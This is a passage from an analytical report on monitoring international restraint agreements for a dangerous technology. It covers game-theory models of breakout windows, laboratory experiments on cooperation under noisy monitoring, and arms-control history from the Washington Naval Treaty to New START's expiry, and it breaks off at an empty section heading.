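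Let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret programme, in expected findings per month, and let w be the window. A breakout escapes detection throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). Keeping this at or below 1.5/2.2 requires

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. Monitoring reduces each side's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from having an agreement instead of a race. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both limits can be met only if the window, w, is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which both countries would support the agreement.

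| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Lowest m that deters | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would leave each side with less than the 1.0 it could get from an open race.

Monitoring at the lowest rate that deters has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued victory more than its rival supposed, would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would require six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. This would lower each side's payoff by 5.2, far more than the agreement is worth to it.

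Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the date of 18.9 months is not a forecast. Halving the monitoring cost moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A two-month delay in restarting moves the date to month 10.9, as does computing power that doubles every three months. If an unanswered breakout were worth more than about 3.9, instead of the assumed 3.2, no agreement would be possible even on the first day.

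The model also assumes that temporarily overtaking the leader is decisive. But in Gan's projection, a leader that waited out the whole pause after being overtaken would still reach the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The claim that the window shrinks is more robust, because it requires only a paused technology and a growing stock of equipment that would speed up a secret programme.

An agreement between near equals is harder to sustain. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon to sustain an agreement at the original monitoring cost. The parties could prolong an agreement by also committing to the same safety research and verifying it. If this reduced the risk under mutual restraint from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent, the agreement could last until month 25.5.

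### When a state learns how strong its rival is

Monitoring can reveal how capable a rival is, as well as whether it is keeping an agreement. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how knowing a rival's capability affects two states that are already racing. Each state divides its effort between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance that the winner's technology causes a disaster for both. The paper calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

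Knowing a rival's capability has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because extra effort would hardly change the result, but those that discover they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. In the extreme case, the slightest lead wins. If enmity (the loss a state suffers if its rival wins safely) is then 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/0.9 for a capability gap Δ below 0.9. A gap of 0.1 gives an 89 per cent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.45 gives a 50 per cent chance. If the gap is at least 0.9, the leader can choose to be completely safe.

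When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a state less advantage, and the calming effect of a known gap in capabilities tends to outweigh the temptation to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Races are safest when states do not know even their own capability, though few governments are likely to know so little.

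They illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, while it had 40. This supports the claim that ignorance can fuel a race. But the United States kept building after it knew it was far ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which fits the claim less well.

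In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) look more closely at the state that is behind. In their model, each state can see how much the other knows, and their knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e measures enmity. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1.

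Consider a laggard with one last chance to act before its rival wins. If it waits, it loses e. If it deploys, it causes a disaster with probability d, and with probability f nothing happens and the rival wins. Its expected loss is then d + fe, so it gambles if

e(1 − f) > d.

Suppose d is 0.11 and f is 0.6. A laggard with e = 0.6 gambles, because e(1 − f) is 0.24, which is more than d. A laggard with e = 0.2 does not gamble, and neither does a bitter enemy whose technology is so poor that f is 0.9. A laggard is therefore dangerous when it is hostile and has a reasonable chance of success. In the full model, such a state becomes more cautious if it catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance more safely.

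Making the technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one low-enmity example, the laggard can hold back when a rushed deployment has a 17 to 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Below 17 per cent, both sides always rush, and the overall risk jumps.

### Why the models disagree about transparency

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is most dangerous when the two states are known to be close, while Stafford and colleagues find that closing the gap can make a race safer. The findings differ mainly because Stafford and colleagues let states wait, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk, so two equal rivals can each hope to get there first. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once and more safety always means less performance, so equal rivals have nothing to wait for. If a dangerous technology never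 becomes safe enough to make waiting worthwhile, Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about close races is probably the better guide.

Transparency looks most useful in the models where a state can punish what it sees. In Debs and Monteiro's argument, the state can attack, and in Gan's model it can restart its programme and fully recover its position. Emery-Xu and colleagues include no such response, so information affects only how hard each side competes. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news does harm when firms doubt that their rival is rational and cannot enforce a promise to stop by starting again. It does not do this harm if both firms are certain that the other is rational.

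The models also differ on how danger affects restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard generally makes restraint easier, because racing becomes less attractive. In Gan's model, a higher hazard can make restraint harder, because restraint depends on a threat to restart the race, and that threat becomes less credible as the race becomes more deadly. When Gan replaces the milder risks in the game with the scenario's estimate of an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather accept being overtaken than respond. An agreement becomes possible only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and it lasts only until month 10.4.

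None of these models includes the military secrets that inspectors might learn. The Fudenberg and Koh models and Gan's also exclude false reports. In Gan's model, the leader restarts only after a true finding, so the agreement never collapses by mistake. In *Racing to Ruin*, a false report that the rival had stopped could be worse than no report, because a firm that believed the report would stop for good while its rival kept racing.

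## Laboratory experiments on cooperation under noisy monitoring

Experimenters can set the expected gain from cheating and the rate of false alarms, which historians can rarely establish for real governments and their intelligence services. Economists have tested the theory of repeated games on paid volunteers, mostly university students, who play the prisoner's dilemma against one another on networked computers.

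### Imitating a lasting rivalry

No experiment can go on forever, so after each round the computer decides at random whether the game continues, using a fixed probability that all the players know. If the probability of continuing is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now, because a player has only a 90 per cent chance of collecting it. The continuation probability therefore stands in for the discount factor δ. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978. In most later experiments, players start another game with a new partner when one ends, and they exchange their points for money at the end of the session.

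The computer makes monitoring noisy by misreporting some choices or reversing them before they take effect, at a rate the players know. Cooperating in these games corresponds to restraint.

The studies award points on different scales, so this section rescales the payoffs below to set mutual cooperation at C = 3 and mutual defection at R = 1, as in the original payoff table. T then measures how tempting it is to cheat, and S measures how badly a betrayed player does in that round.

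### When everyone can see

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016), a survey published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018, pooled data from 15 papers on games with perfect monitoring, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Stretching or shifting the point scale had no measurable effect on cooperation, so the conversion used here should be harmless.

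Beginners hardly respond to the prospect of a long relationship, but subjects respond much more as they gain experience. With T = 4 and S = 0, the survey's estimates imply that 49 per cent of subjects cooperate in the first round of their first game if the continuation probability is about 0.1, and 62 per cent if it is about 0.9. By their fifteenth game, these rates are 20 and 81 per cent respectively.

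Theory predicts the averages fairly well. In the first round of the seventh game, 49 per cent of players cooperated where lasting cooperation was an equilibrium and 14 per cent where it was not. But cooperation varied widely among the games where it was an equilibrium, and much of that variation came from differences in S, the payoff that does not appear in the trigger-strategy formula.

S matters because a player can't be sure what the partner will do. The trigger strategy beats defecting from the start only if the partner is likely enough to have chosen it too, and a lower S raises the probability required. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculated this threshold probability for each experiment and found high cooperation only where it was very low. Two of the games had a continuation probability of 0.875, and cooperation was an equilibrium in both. In one, T was 3.67 and S was 0.33, so the threshold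 was 5 per cent, and 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. In the other, T was 4 and S was −6, so the threshold was 35 per cent, and only about a third cooperated. When the threshold was above one half, people cooperated about as often as they do in a single play.

### Payoffs as the signal gets worse

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, varied how noisy a shared signal was. Their 240 subjects at Ohio State University played with T = 3.67, S = 0.78 and, in the repeated games, a continuation probability of 0.9. After each round both partners saw the same number. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, but a random error moved it up or down. This put the subjects in the position of the firms in Green and Porter's cartel. One control group got no signal. Another saw every choice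 but changed partners after each round, so its members had no continuing relationship to protect.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 1 means constant mutual cooperation and 0 means constant mutual defection. The middle column shows the most players could get in any symmetric equilibrium based on the shared signal.

| Typical error in the signal (standard deviation) | Best payoff in theory | Payoff in the laboratory |
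|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round | 0 | 0.42 |

Payoffs fell as the noise rose, as theory predicts. They were below the theoretical maximum when the signal was good and above it when the signal was poor. This does not show that people can do without monitoring, because subjects with the noisiest signal did not do significantly better than those who met a new partner every round. Aoyagi and Fréchette had chosen payoffs that favour cooperation, and a betrayed player got only 0.22 less than in mutual defection. Much of the cooperation at high noise was therefore probably a willingness to take a small risk, not a response to the threat of retaliation. The effect of experience supports this interpretation, since cooperation rose from game to game in the three groups where it can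 be sustained in theory and fell in the other three.

At the middle noise level, though, the payoff of 0.70 was well above what subjects earned with changing partners, so even a poor signal helped somewhat. Most behaviour fitted a simple rule of cooperating if the latest number was above a cutoff and defecting otherwise. When the signal was noisier, subjects used a lower cutoff, so they kept cooperating after worse numbers.

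### Overlooking a first offence

Lenient players wait for more than one sign of defection before they retaliate, and forgiving players go back to cooperating after they retaliate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied both habits in 384 subjects at a Harvard laboratory. Subjects earned $22 on average. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

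In the main treatments, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players saw the move that took effect but could not tell whether their partner had intended it. This noise resembles an accidental breach, or a breach by a unit acting without orders, more than it resembles a faulty sensor.

A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. When the partner's benefit was 3 (T = 7 and S = −3 on the common scale), constant defection was the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds. They cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when the benefit was 4 (T = 5 and S = −1, close to the original payoff table), 61 per cent when it was 5 and 59 per cent when it was 8. These figures come from the last four games of each session, when subjects had some practice.

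With the benefit at 8 (T = 3.67 and S = 0.33), Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate.

| Chance that the computer reverses a move | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation the round after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

An error rate of 1/16 did not measurably reduce cooperation, apparently because subjects became much more lenient and forgiving. At an error rate of 1/8, leniency and forgiveness no longer offset the noise. Many subjects said afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error.

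Their reasoning was sound. In the treatment with the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, about 23 per cent of players seem to have intended to defect in every round. Suppose everyone else intends to cooperate. If a partner appears to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, the two observations cancel out, and the chance that the partner is one of the constant defectors is still 23 per cent. If the partner appears to defect again in the third round, the chance rises to 68 per cent.

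Against the mix of strategies in that treatment, the lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would also have done well. It would have earned 29.7 points a game, compared with 24.0 for the permanent trigger strategy and 21.0 for constant defection. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists one successful replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

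A population that plays tit-for-two-tats is easy to exploit, however, because a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating rarely triggers retaliation. Against the actual mix of strategies, someone who defected once at the start and then played tit-for-two-tats would have done slightly better than anyone else, though the gain was only 0.2 per cent with the highest benefit. Almost nobody tried this. With a benefit of 4, the best strategy would have gained about 5 per cent by defecting once and then playing a permanent trigger that waits for three bad rounds in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that subjects had too little time to discover such strategies, but a hostile government with a staff of analysts might search more thoroughly.

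### Shared and private evidence

Theorists expected private monitoring to be a serious obstacle to cooperation, because a player who responds to a false alarm that the partner has not seen can start retaliation that neither wanted. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* by changing only what players could see. Expected payoffs were the same throughout (T = 3.71, S = 0.29), the continuation probability was 0.9, and noisy reports were wrong 10 per cent of the time.

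One group saw their partners' actual choices (perfect monitoring). In a second group, both partners saw both noisy reports (public monitoring), and in a third, each player saw only the noisy report about the partner (private monitoring). The first two groups had 134 subjects in total. In the first rounds of the last four games, 65 per cent cooperated under perfect monitoring, 73 per cent under public and 61 per cent under private.

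Subjects adapted to noise by using more lenient strategies. The most common cooperative strategies were all lenient under both kinds of noisy monitoring, while none were under perfect monitoring. Subjects were less forgiving under private monitoring than under public monitoring, and many used versions of the permanent trigger that wait for two or three bad reports in a row. Aoyagi and colleagues also found that partners matched each other's moves slightly less often when reports were private. This may partly explain why subjects forgave less, since it is hard for two players to agree on when a quarrel is over if one player's retaliation looks unprovoked to the other.

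In an experiment reviewed in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, Matsushima and Toyama gave players private reports of each other's moves that were right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. The continuation probability was 0.967, so games lasted about thirty rounds on average. In the first round, 78 per cent of players cooperated with the more accurate reports and 44 per cent with the less accurate ones. The survey's estimates imply that about 43 per cent would have cooperated if the game had been played only once with the same payoffs, so repetition seems to have added nothing to first-round cooperation when the reports were that inaccurate.

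In a small experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, the computer occasionally gave both players the payoff of someone who had been betrayed. Players who learned afterwards that the computer had interfered cooperated in 68 per cent of their choices, compared with 21 per cent among players who never found out. Only 16 people took part, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but the result suggests that explaining an incident afterwards can greatly increase cooperation.

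Private information reduced cooperation more when partners changed. Duffy and Ochs put subjects in groups and paired them anew each round, so that each saw only their own encounters. Aoyagi and colleagues report that cooperation broke down even in groups small enough that the fear of one defection spreading through the group could, in theory, have sustained it. A state that suspects one of several rivals is in a similar position.

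Not all experiments find this much cooperation. In an experiment by Rojas, subjects acted as sellers and had to work out a competitor's output from their own profits. They cooperated between 24 and 34 per cent of the time, compared with 21 to 45 per cent when they had full information, so noise was not the main reason they cooperated so little.

### What people say about what others cannot see

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) had participants play a game in which the computer made errors, and let them tell each other which move they had intended. Nobody could check these messages. Most were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally.

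Messages raised cooperation when cooperating brought high returns and lowered it when the returns were low. Arechar and colleagues conclude that nonbinding messages help only people who already have a selfish reason to cooperate, which fits Farrell and Rabin's view that a promise is credible if the speaker will want to keep it. The drop in cooperation at low returns is more surprising. It may have happened because messages let cheats blame the computer for a deliberate defection.

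Awaya and Krishna's scheme depends on players reporting what they have seen, rather than what they intended, because it detects cheating when the two sides' reports stop matching. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested part of this idea in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*. A computer showed both players both signals, as if everyone had reported truthfully. The experiment therefore tested whether people can use matching reports, but not whether they would report honestly.

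The analysis covers 136 students at the University of Konstanz, who played with T = 4.6, S = −0.6 and a continuation probability of 0.8. Each signal was wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one treatment, the two signals always matched if both players had made the same choice, so a mismatch proved that exactly one of them had defected. In the other treatment, the errors in the two signals were independent. In theory, players can sustain full cooperation in the first treatment but, with these payoffs, no cooperation in the second.

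Cooperation was 78 per cent with linked signals and 79 per cent without. Subjects understood the link. With it, about 40 per cent defected permanently after the first mismatch, and another 16 per cent retaliated more briefly. Without it, 76 per cent behaved as if they would cooperate whatever the signals showed. Proof of cheating made people stricter, and because some players did cheat, cooperation fell faster with linked signals, by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds compared with 9 without them. Bao and colleagues point out that the continuation probability of 0.8 was just below the 0.81 at which cooperation without linked signals becomes an equilibrium, which may have helped the group without them to cooperate.

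Partners could chat freely for two minutes before every game. Nearly all used the time to coordinate, most often by proposing that both cooperate. Promises and expressions of trust or distrust were much rarer, at 15 per cent of cases with linked signals and 3 per cent without, and almost nobody discussed what to do after a mismatch. Simple proposals seem to have contributed more to cooperation than promises or threats, but every group could chat, so the experiment does not show how much cooperation the chat produced. In the earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, *Negotiating Cooperation Under Uncertainty*, subjects who chatted before a noisy game cooperated at a high rate at first, then less and less.

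Talk can also weaken deterrence if partners use it to call off a punishment that would hurt them both. Embrey and colleagues looked for this effect in a game where subjects chose how much effort to put into a joint project, saw only whether it succeeded, and could make non-binding agreements about what to do after a success or a failure. Players who know they will talk each other out of harsh punishments should settle for medium effort, which milder punishments can sustain. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, subjects rarely chose medium effort, so the worry about cancelled punishments may be exaggerated. However, forgiving strategies became more common in the versions of the game where theory favours short punishments.

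### From students to governments

In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that students cooperate mostly for strategic reasons. In games where cooperation is an equilibrium, people who give money away to strangers are no more likely to cooperate than people who keep it. In one study, most players said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run. Dal Bó and Fréchette also find no robust effect of gender, risk aversion or training in economics. The experiments would have little bearing on rival states if students cooperated mainly out of kindness, so these findings make it more plausible that officials pursuing national advantage would respond to the same incentives.

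The prospect of a long future has only a weak effect on cooperation in the first game students play, but a large one by their fifteenth. Governments get few chances to practise, so the result for beginners may be the better guide when a government negotiates over a new technology for the first time. Diplomats can partly make up for this by studying earlier agreements, but the technology and the rival may both have changed since.

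The subjects also decided alone and fast. In the Harvard experiment, they chose between options neutrally labelled A and B in an average of 1.3 seconds. Governments have months to investigate a suspicious report, which should make it easier to overlook one that has an innocent explanation. But they also answer to legislatures, armed forces and allies, and a leader who excuses an apparent violation may lose support at home. These experiments can't show whether the extra time or the political pressure matters more.

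High stakes alone need not change the result, because behaviour seems to depend on the proportions between the payoffs. If the losses from a race and from being betrayed both grew a thousandfold, the threshold of trust would not change. But a decisive secret advance lowers S by far more than it lowers R. In the laboratory, a betrayed player loses a little money and soon meets a new partner. Even there, cooperation fell to about a third when S was −6, and S may be far lower for a state that could lose its independence. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how readily such states would trust each other.

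Monitoring in most of these experiments was also much better than a state can expect against a well-hidden programme. Signals arrived after every round, and in most of the experiments they were right at least 80 per cent of the time. When they were right only 60 per cent of the time, cooperation was no higher than one would expect in a game played only once.

Leniency becomes dangerous when the response window is short. In the earlier example, monitoring reports cheating with probability q = 0.5 and gives a false alarm with probability p = 0.05. A state that waits for two alarms in a row would mistakenly punish an honest rival after 420 periods on average, compared with 20 if it acted on the first alarm. But it would also take an average of six periods, instead of two, to respond to a rival that cheated continuously. If the state has to respond within three periods, waiting for a second alarm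 in a row lowers its chance of responding in time from 88 to 38 per cent.

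## Historical cases of agreements on visible and concealable weapons

Unlike players in an experiment, governments have had to guess how often a signal will mislead them. Over the past century, they have mostly limited weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. They have made fewer agreements on weapons that a state could produce in an ordinary-looking factory, and some signatories to those agreements cheated for years.

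### Battleships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of capital ships that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could each have. It also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller warships. Neither treaty provided for inspections.

The governments thought they could do without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Coe and Vaynman quote British, American and French officials who were confident they would hear of one being built. Nobody could tell from a distance whether a ship was slightly too heavy, but the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, expected to notice any large excess.

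*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) notes that Germany and Japan both cheated on their interwar commitments. Germany had accepted a 35,000-ton limit on battleships in agreements with Britain, but its *Bismarck* came to nearly 42,000 tons. But cheating did not end the naval treaties. Japan openly gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 because it would no longer accept a battle fleet only 60 per cent as large as the American one.

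The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could quickly expand its army from trained civilians, and an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors might have made such limits workable. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought it had worked.

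Britain would not accept inspectors at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen so low that the country depended on other governments not finding out. Officials also feared that France would learn through inspections that Britain could not keep its promise in the 1925 Locarno Treaty to help defend France against a German attack. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much through inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

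These papers are good evidence that governments took the security risks of inspections seriously. They don't show that safe inspections would have produced a deal. Germany demanded the right to arm as heavily as its neighbours, and France wanted to keep Germany weaker. Inspectors could have counted German soldiers, but the two countries disagreed about how many Germany should have.

Another possible explanation is that governments singled out battleships as offensive weapons. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in the records. States argued over which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

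### Underground explosions and earthquakes

Fallout from a nuclear test in the atmosphere drifts across borders, where aircraft can collect it. Other countries may detect nothing from an underground test except a tremor, and in the late 1950s seismologists could not always tell a small test from an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union would accept only voluntary inspections because it regarded compulsory ones as espionage.

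By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle and were arguing about how many to allow. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground.

The difficulty of detecting underground tests clearly shaped this treaty, but military leaders also wanted the exemption so that they could go on testing. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that American presidents usually have to win military support for an arms treaty by funding other weapons. To win that support, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, so the treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed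 the development of weapons.

Detection improved over the following decades. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, whereas in most earthquakes two masses of rock slide past each other. These motions produce different mixtures of seismic waves, and better instruments made the difference easier to see. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. To verify the limit, they had to estimate how large each explosion was, which is harder than detecting it.

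In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the 1974 treaty's limit on the size of nuclear tests. This was a false alarm. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty finally came into force in 1990 with new rules for on-site measurement. Cooperation lowered the false-alarm probability, p, in a way neither side could have managed alone.

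In 1996 negotiators completed a ban on all nuclear explosions, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its monitoring network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the explosion was under one kiloton. A state might still hide a very small test, or muffle a larger one by setting it off in a big underground cavity.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when opponents doubted both that the United States could detect every test and that it could maintain its own weapons without testing. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Better monitoring made a wider ban possible, but several governments still preferred to keep the option of testing.

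### Counting launchers from space

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of bombers, missile defences, and medium- and long-range missiles. It asked for extensive on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. American officials also had private doubts about inspections, because Soviet inspectors might learn secrets about American warheads. In 1972 the two governments limited launchers for long-range missiles in the SALT I agreement, without on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year limited missile defences.

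Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to reconnaissance satellites, which made it possible to count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. SALT I limited silos and submarines, a choice that is hard to explain without reference to monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman's account of the timing is weaker. They put fifteen years between the two negotiations and say that the change in between was the launch of American spy satellites. But American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, four years before the freeze proposal. The satellites improved a good deal after 1964, but so did the Soviet arsenal. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in an American lead, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. The SALT talks began only after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).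 Because satellite surveillance and the balance of arsenals both changed between 1964 and 1972, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

SALT I limited only what satellites could count. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreement set no limit on warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union fitted several to each missile, and during the 1970s they added thousands of warheads to their arsenals without breaking the agreement.

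Satellites helped enforce the ABM Treaty, which required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union denied any violation until 1989, when it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The long dispute did little harm, because one unfinished radar could not defend the country and the United States had years to respond.

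The treaty ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew, although Russia was complying. Perkovich writes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to leave them, and suggests that cheating may be less risky for a state without opposition parties or a free press. Open withdrawal can damage an agreement as much as cheating, but it gives the rival notice and therefore the whole response window to act.

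### Inspectors for mobile missiles

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the intermediate-range missiles that both superpowers aimed at targets in and around Europe. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. In 1981 the United States proposed eliminating them, and it later demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The offer may not have been entirely serious, since Perkovich describes it as partly a way to win congressional support for spending on new weapons.

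Soviet officials feared that inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover. As an agreement came closer, American officials began to worry about the same thing, because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology and advanced radar. Critics called on-site inspection the "Fruit Loops" proposal because inspectors might even claim access to a breakfast cereal factory. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. The United States had demanded intrusive inspections but retreated when it might have to accept them itself, which is probably the best evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory.

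The United States and the Soviet Union settled on narrower inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through a closed canister while revealing little else. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules permitted. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty.

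Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspections had mainly been an effort to hide such weaknesses.

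Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Soviet government had learned that inspections were less dangerous than it had thought. But Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, also wanted better relations with the West and firmer control over his own armed forces, so he had reasons to play down the danger. If a leader's wish for an agreement affects how risky inspections look to him, the perceived risk cannot fully explain why he agreed.

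### A violation that nobody corrected

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States therefore depended on its own intelligence when Russia developed a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. According to American officials, Russia tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over distances below the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could look legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

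Russia began testing the 9M729 cruise missile in about 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. By 2017 Russia was deploying the missile. Russia insisted that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States tried talks, sanctions against Russian manufacturers and research on a missile of its own. None of these worked, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

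Detection had taken around five years, but the response was the larger failure. Coe and Vaynman mention the dilemma that a government publishing its evidence of cheating may reveal how it obtained that evidence. In this case, the NATO allies did not jointly endorse the accusation until late 2018. Leaving the treaty was also a weak punishment, because it freed Russia to build the missiles openly while the United States had none ready to deploy.

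Russia may no longer have wanted the treaty. Perkovich suggests Moscow may have come to think the balance of forces had shifted against it since 1987. Russian leaders had complained for years that other countries, including China, could build missiles that Russia could not. In the payoff notation, the threat of a race deters a state only while C is greater than R. A state that would be content with an open race has little reason to fear one, even if cheating is certain to be detected (q = 1).

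### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Because a satellite cannot count the warheads inside a missile, the treaty also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts. The inspections never resumed. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in the treaty, citing Western policy in the war in Ukraine, among other reasons. It stopped exchanging data but promised to keep to the treaty's limits.

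Russia seems to have kept to the limits fairly well. In its compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of that year. A report in January 2026 estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News. Without inspectors, the United States could still rule out a large violation but not a small one. It is less clear why Russia held back. It may have feared an American response or had no use for more deployed warheads.

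New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead, and a week later Russia said that it would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, complained that the treaty did not cover Russia's larger stock of tactical nuclear weapons, as Arms Control Today reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Better monitoring of the existing limits would not have met this objection, because it concerned which weapons the treaty covered.

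In November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of their three countries, in Shenzhen. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they announced talks on reducing nuclear risks but no limits on weapons. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. Beijing wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit. Xi also proposed a system for the three powers to communicate in a crisis.

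### Talking without limiting weapons

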